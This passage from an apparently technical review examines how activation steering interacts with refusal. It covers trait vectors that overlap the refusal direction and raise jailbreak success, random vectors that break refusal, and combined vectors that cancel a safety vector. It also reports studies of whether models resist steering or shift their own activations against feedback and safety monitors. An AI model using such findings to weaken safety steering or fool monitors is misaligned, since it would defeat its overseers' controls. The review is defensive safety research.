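| Qwen2.5-32B | −193.4 | 88% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, a vector with a cosine of −0.2 would raise attack success by about 39 points per unit of strength, ignoring the fitted line's intercept. Even a modest overlap can therefore make attacks much more successful. The fits use few vectors (the published statistics for Qwen2.5-3B imply about nine), but five of the six models show the same strong pattern.

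This suggests removing the overlap before steering. If r has length one, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Li and colleagues report that this consistently reduced the vectors' effect on attack success. This result is better evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the suspected cause.

### Unrelated vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*

Vectors with almost no overlap with the refusal direction can also weaken refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with random directions and with features from a sparse autoencoder, which represent concepts such as brand identity. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the unsteered models answered none of them. Their judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text did not inflate the measured rate of compliance.

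When steered with random vectors, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time. Steering Llama with concept features led to the same average rate, 4.6%. According to the paper's summary, random steering produced harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time across models and prompts.

Results varied a lot around these averages. Of 1,000 concept features, 817 made Llama answer at least one harmful request and 353 made it answer at least five, but the most damaging feature made it answer only 35 of the 100 requests. Random steering made Llama answer 13% of requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% of those about economic harm. Early and middle layers were more vulnerable than late ones.

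The steering in the main test on Llama was strong, with each vector 0.75 times as long as a typical activation, yet MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%. In a separate test on a single request, steering with concept features caused harmful answers 1% of the time at this strength and 0.2% of the time at a strength of 0.5. Weaker steering may therefore be much less risky, but a test of general ability wouldn't show when the steering had become strong enough to be dangerous.

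The 30 most damaging features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. They barely overlapped with it, since a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The harm also transferred poorly between kinds of request, whereas a vector that simply lowered refusal should have weakened it more broadly. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering instead disrupts the nonlinear processing in early and middle layers that leads to a refusal.

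This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but both could be right. Li and colleagues calculate the slope by subtracting the attack success rate at a negative strength from the rate at a positive one. If a strong vector raised attack success by 10 points in both directions, the slope would be zero, so the regression would not detect the kind of damage that Korznikov and colleagues describe. Overlap probably explains most of the large effects of trait vectors under jailbreaks, while general disruption adds a smaller and less predictable risk when steering is strong.

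### Interactions between several vectors

An operator might use a safety vector together with others for tone and format. If they all act at the same layer, and r has length one, their combined effect on the refusal component is

s = λ₁(v₁ · r) + λ₂(v₂ · r) + … + λₙ(vₙ · r)

Suppose the safety vector adds 5, while a tone vector and a format vector each subtract 1.5. A jailbroken request starts with a component of 3, and the threshold is still 6.

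| Vectors in use | Combined effect s | Component of jailbroken request | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Answers |
| Safety | +5 | 8 | Refuses |
| Safety and tone | +3.5 | 6.5 | Refuses |
| Safety and format | +3.5 | 6.5 | Refuses |
| All three | +2 | 5 | Answers |

The safety vector passes when tested alone or with either of the other vectors, but fails when the operator uses all three. The operator must therefore test it together with every other vector that will be active, at the strengths that will be used. None of these four studies added a refusal vector alongside the vectors it tested, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown.

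Removing each vector's overlap with refusal would bring the sum back to 5 in this example. It wouldn't prevent the disruption in *The Rogue Scalpel*, where the vectors barely overlapped with refusal. The sum also leaves out effects between layers. A tone vector at an earlier layer could change the activations that a conditional safety method depends on. AlphaSteer's null space, for instance, is computed from harmless prompts run without other steering, so an added vector might make the method steer harmless prompts or miss harmful ones.

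Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial tests whenever a developer changes a vector, its strength or its layers. A short list of harmful requests won't be enough, because if a vector makes a model answer 5 out of 100 harmful requests, a random sample of 10 from that set will miss all five more than half the time. A provider that let customers choose their own vectors would also struggle to test every configuration in advance, since five optional vectors give 32 combinations even at fixed strengths.

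## Experiments on prompting a model to counteract its own steering

Countersteering takes more than a prompt that overpowers the steering vector, because the model itself has to cancel the vector's effect. The evidence comes from studies of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The content of a prompt shifts the activations against the vector. To show this, a researcher has to measure the activations along the vector's direction with and without that content. Adversarial suffixes and many-shot examples both cause such shifts, whether or not anyone is steering the model.
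- The model corrects text that has gone off course. This requires replies that recover while the vector is active, and evidence that the model doesn't restart in the same way without steering.
- The model regulates its activations when a prompt asks it to. Here, the activations have to move as instructed while the text stays the same. If the model can choose its words, different words will bring different activations, which could explain the change without any self-regulation.

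### How to tell a response from a shift

Suppose the software adds 5 to a model's activation along an honesty direction. In this invented example, two prompts both reduce the steered component from 7 to 4, but in different ways:

| Prompt | Steering off | Steering on | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Content that pushes against honesty | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Instruction that makes the model cancel the vector | 2 | 4 | 2 |

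The hostile content lowers the component by 3 with or without steering, so the vector still has its full effect. The instruction lowers the component only when steering is on, removing 3 of the 5 that the vector adds. As with the reworded persona questions, distinguishing these two effects requires a comparison with the unsteered model.

Many-shot prompts seem to work the same way as the hostile content, because Bigelow and colleagues' formula fits the steered models well without a term for interaction between the examples and the vector.

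A steering vector can also lose some of its effect regardless of the prompt. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that ordinary activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and that successive layers pull a displaced activation back into one of them. Steering would then work by moving the activation into a different basin. If the software added 5 and later layers removed 2 on every prompt, a neutral prompt would show an effect of 3. Experiments should therefore measure countersteering against the effect on a neutral prompt, not against the amount added.

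### Recovery in the middle of a reply

The best evidence that models can correct steered text comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They use the term endogenous steering resistance for a model's recovery, partway through a reply, from steering that has pushed it off the subject. Their test had four steps:

1. The model received one of 38 requests to explain how to do something, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping.
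2. The software added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject at every token of the reply, at one layer.
3. The researchers adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Unsteered replies averaged about 91.
4. A language model acting as judge split the reply wherever the model explicitly started again. It scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the unrelated subject.

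A reply counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one example, the model was asked about calculating probabilities while being steered with a feature representing body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still mentioned a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

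Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 replies. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters each recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The study can't show whether Llama-3.3-70B recovered more often because of its size, its architecture or its training.

The researchers then told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off-topic. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The middle column is calculated from the other two, and the last row comes from an experiment described below.

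| Condition | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the reply | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | – | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 51% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with the instruction | 31.7% | 47% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 51% | 2.8% |

The instruction made the model restart its reply about four times as often, but only around half of the restarts improved the reply, with or without the instruction. First attempts scored about the same with the instruction as without it, so it didn't stop the steering vector from taking effect. This is evidence that a prompt can make a model repair steered text more often, but not that it can make a model keep its activations steady.

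Other versions of the instruction told the model that it was being steered and named the feature. These also helped Llama-3.3-70B, but less than the general instruction to get back on track. Giving the model a reason to check its text apparently helped more than giving it information about the vector.

In a test at ten steering strengths, recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering made the text repetitive and recovery difficult. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the rates leave out any silent recovery. A broader judge that also looked for gradual recovery proved unreliable when compared with a human's ratings.

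### Whether the model detects the vector or reads its own text

A restart could mean that something in the model detects the disturbance to its activations, or only that the model has processed its own off-topic words as it processes any other text. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. When the researchers steered the model on the same requests, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text can therefore cause a restart without steering, but steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

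This result leaves open whether a model can detect a vector more directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a stricter test that requires a model's report on its internal state not to depend on its own earlier output. Lindsey added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it could have shown up in the reply. But the prompt had explained that someone might inject a thought, and a model that can report a vector can't necessarily cancel it.

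McKenzie and colleagues also studied why the model stayed on the subject after a restart, since the software was still adding the vector. One possibility is that any recent on-topic text helps the model continue on-topic. They compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 episodes of recovery and a simpler relevance score:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reply with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
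| Continuation of an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The borrowed passage was as long as the text after the restart. It raised the score by 22 points, while the natural recovery raised it by 46, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than a generic passage, or from some internal process that begins with the restart.

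Selection may also explain part of the difference. These episodes were all recoveries by the study's definition, so the model's own text had to be fairly good for them to be included. The continuations of borrowed passages had no such requirement. A fairer comparison would sample several continuations by the steered model from its own correction and score all of them.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They paired replies with the wrong requests and found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead zeroed other features with similar activity, the rate was 4.2%, which was within the margin of error. On 20 new requests, the recovery rate was 5.0%, and removing the 26 features cut it by 30% to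 45%.

The 26 features seem to play some causal role in recovery, but they don't look like a simple detector of off-topic text. About half were more active when the text was on-topic, and removing either half reduced recovery. Most recoveries still happened with all 26 removed.

### Why off-topic steering is a poor substitute for safety steering

The vectors in these tests represented unrelated subjects, not refusal, honesty or any other safety value. McKenzie and colleagues also excluded features with abstract labels, reasoning that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Their example was a label describing the assistant diplomatically declining a request, so the filter was likely to remove the features most similar to a refusal vector.

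This matters because a model needs to see text that looks wrong before it restarts its answer. A paragraph about body positions is out of place in an explanation of probability, but a refusal is a normal reply for a chat model and the right one for a harmful request. Refusals also tend to be short, which leaves the model little text to correct. Steering for honesty or compassion affects a whole reply and might give the model more to react to, but an honest reply doesn't look like a mistake either.

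Recovery could still weaken safety steering in some cases. For example, a steered model that wrongly refuses a harmless request might recover because the refusal conflicts with the request, which would reduce over-refusal. McKenzie and colleagues warn that recovery might also interfere with useful steering, but they list steering towards harmful content or honesty as an open question. The rise from 3.8% to 14.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often a prompt could undo a refusal vector.

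### Instructions to think about a concept

Other experiments test whether a model can change its activations on request. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how closely their activations matched a vector for that word. The match was stronger when the models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but both instructions produced a stronger match than not mentioning the word at all. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

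Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 25 open-weight models of 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied neutral sentences, and the researchers projected its activations onto a direction for a concept named in the prompt. All the models could strengthen the concept in their activations on request, and nearly all could adjust its strength when told to think about it at an intensity from 1 to 4. None could confine the change to a particular layer.

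Suppression was much more limited. Telling the model not to think about a concept mostly returned the concept's strength to its level without any instruction, not below it. In the copying task, the model only has to avoid the rise caused by mentioning the concept, but to cancel a steering vector, it would have to offset something that the software keeps adding. Neither study gave these instructions to a model while steering it along the same direction, so it's unknown whether suppression would work in that case.

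Controlling activations and recovering from steering also seem to be at least partly separate abilities. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in Kowalski and colleagues' tests of activation control, yet it almost never recovered from steering in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. Larger models weren't consistently better at controlling their activations.

The copying tests keep the written sentence almost constant, but the prompt names the concept. Some of the effect could therefore be the ordinary effect of a prompt's words on later tokens. Feedback experiments are meant to avoid this by giving the model a score without saying what it measures.

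### The dispute over feedback

In neurofeedback, a person watches a signal derived from their own brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in activation space and gave the model sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations on it fell along that direction. The model then had to imitate one of the labels.

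The researchers measured control with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average when imitating label 1 − average when imitating label 0) / standard deviation

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so averages of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 would give a d of 1. In one version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other, the researchers supplied a sentence unrelated to the label. The activations moved as instructed in both versions, though much less with the supplied sentence. Control was strongest along a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and was generally stronger in larger models and later layers.

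Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that the model may only have recognised a pattern in the text. If sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, which will produce the right activations. Anyone who read the examples could do the same without access to the activations. Replacing the model's sentence with one the researchers supply doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still have been preparing to write a moral sentence, and the activations could reflect that preparation.

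Their own test gave the model no labelled examples. The model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to raise its score on a scale of 0 to 100, without being told what the score meant. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations. In one condition, activations scored higher if they looked positive, moral or true, depending on the dataset. In another, they scored higher if they looked like the opposite, and in a third, the scores were random. If the model could control its activations, they should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

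The study covered four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures, giving 120 comparisons. The expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of them, but always small, with effect sizes below 0.5. The sentiment dataset accounted for 24 of the 45, and the dataset of true and false statements for only 8. Classifier scores for sentiment at the middle layer rose over time even when the feedback rewarded lower scores.

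Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models didn't show reliable control. That is reasonable as a judgement about the size and consistency of the effects, but 45 results stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, more than chance would normally produce. The researchers note that failing the task doesn't rule out the ability.

### Separating skill at writing from self-control

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the objection by letting one model write for another. They consider three ways in which feedback could change a model's score:

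- The writer learns from the conversation which sentences score well.
- The model uses access to its own activations to choose sentences.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Only the last two involve control of a model's own activations. The researchers used 42 measures of activations, most chosen to have no obvious connection with the meaning of the text. They scaled each measure so that 100 points covered the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences. They also ran matching sessions with random scores to account for changes that happen in any long conversation.

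Five models each wrote freely for themselves and for the other four. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three moved their own scores by no more than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts to their own.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers fitted a simple sum to the cases in which one model wrote for another:

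expected movement = average + skill of the writer + sensitivity of the model being measured

If access to its own activations helped a model choose sentences, it would do better than this expectation when writing for itself, but no model did significantly better. Sentences from weak writers also failed to move the scores of Gemma and Qwen. If those two models had been changing how they processed every sentence, even these sentences should have moved their scores. The 24 points are therefore mainly evidence that Gemma can learn from feedback what to write.

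The second experiment removed the choice of words. The researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model generated nothing, and tested ten models. They measured

(real − random feedback, told to raise the score) − (real − random feedback, told to lower it)

where each term is the model's actual score. Suppose the scores under the instruction to raise are 54 with real feedback and 52 with random feedback, and the scores under the instruction to lower are 51 and 50.5. The result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. Any effect of real feedback that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

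| Model | Free writing: movement as instructed | Fixed sentence: gap between instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not tested | 1.1 points |
| Seven other models | Within 1 point of zero in the three tested | Within 0.2 points of zero |

The columns use the same scale but show different measures. A gap of 1.8 points between the two instructions means that each moved the score by an average of only 0.9 points, so the contrast with free writing is larger than it looks.

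The small figures are still the real evidence for self-control, because with the words fixed, the model can't raise its score by writing a better sentence. If the activations on that sentence still move as instructed, the model must be processing it differently. Of the three models, Gemma had the largest effect with free writing and the smallest with a fixed sentence, which suggests that the two tasks depend on different abilities.

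The random scores vary more erratically than real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that this affects the model differently under the two instructions. They therefore trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and remain when averaged across measures. The effects in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and persisted, while Gemma's appeared only near the end. When the team repeated the fixed-sentence test with safety monitors, no model learned to lower a monitor's score, but one model could raise it.

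Baldelli and colleagues' results are closer to Aoki and colleagues' than their conclusions might suggest. Both studies found that a fixed sentence had small effects, and none in many of the cases tested. Baldelli and colleagues count these effects as limited control, whereas Aoki and colleagues emphasise that they are unreliable. The simpler explanation could still account for the larger effects that Ji-An and colleagues found with free writing.

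### The missing comparison with safety steering

No study shows whether a shift of 1.8 points is too small to cancel a safety vector. Steering studies usually give the strength as a multiple of a particular vector or as a share of the activation's length, while Baldelli and colleagues' points refer to the variation between ordinary sentences. If their measures roughly follow a normal distribution, 1.8 points is about 0.08 standard deviations, which is small next to that variation. However, nobody has reported how far a typical refusal vector would move the same measures.

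The directions also differ, because none of the 42 measures that Baldelli and colleagues averaged over was a refusal direction. Since training involves refusal directly, a model might have more or less control over it than over those measures.

A common scale would require researchers to apply the vector and the instruction to the same model and measure both effects along the same direction. If E is the effect of steering, as in the first table, then

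share of steering cancelled = (E with neutral prompt − E with instruction) / E with neutral prompt

In the invented example, this is (5 − 2) / 5, or 60%. Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds scale covers steering and prompt content, but no one has added self-regulation to it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would use a refusal or honesty vector at a strength that already works as a defence. It would run each request with steering on and with steering off, each time with either an instruction to resist outside influence or a neutral instruction of the same length. Comparing the four combinations would show what share of the steering effect the instruction to resist cancels.

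The researchers would first keep the reply fixed, as Baldelli and colleagues did, so that any cancellation had to come from how the model processed the text. They would then let the model write freely. If the vector then lost much more of its effect, the likely cause would be the model correcting its own reply, as in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments.

Experiments should also vary the vector's strength. The shift caused by the prompt should grow with that strength if the model is responding to the vector, but stay about the same if the prompt's content merely pushes against it. Adding random vectors of equal length would show whether the model responds specifically to the safety vector or the instruction makes it resist any disturbance. This control would also help catch a misleading result, because an instruction could move the activations to a region where later layers happen to weaken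 all steering.

The test would need to measure behaviour as well as activations. A model that cancels a tenth of a refusal vector might still refuse every harmful request, or it might start to answer if it was already close to the threshold. The test would also need harmless requests, since an instruction that reduced over-refusal without making the model answer harmful requests would be an improvement. The experiment would be most informative on larger and more recent models, because the largest model in the recovery experiments had 70 billion parameters and the fixed-sentence test with the clearest positive results stopped at 32 billion.
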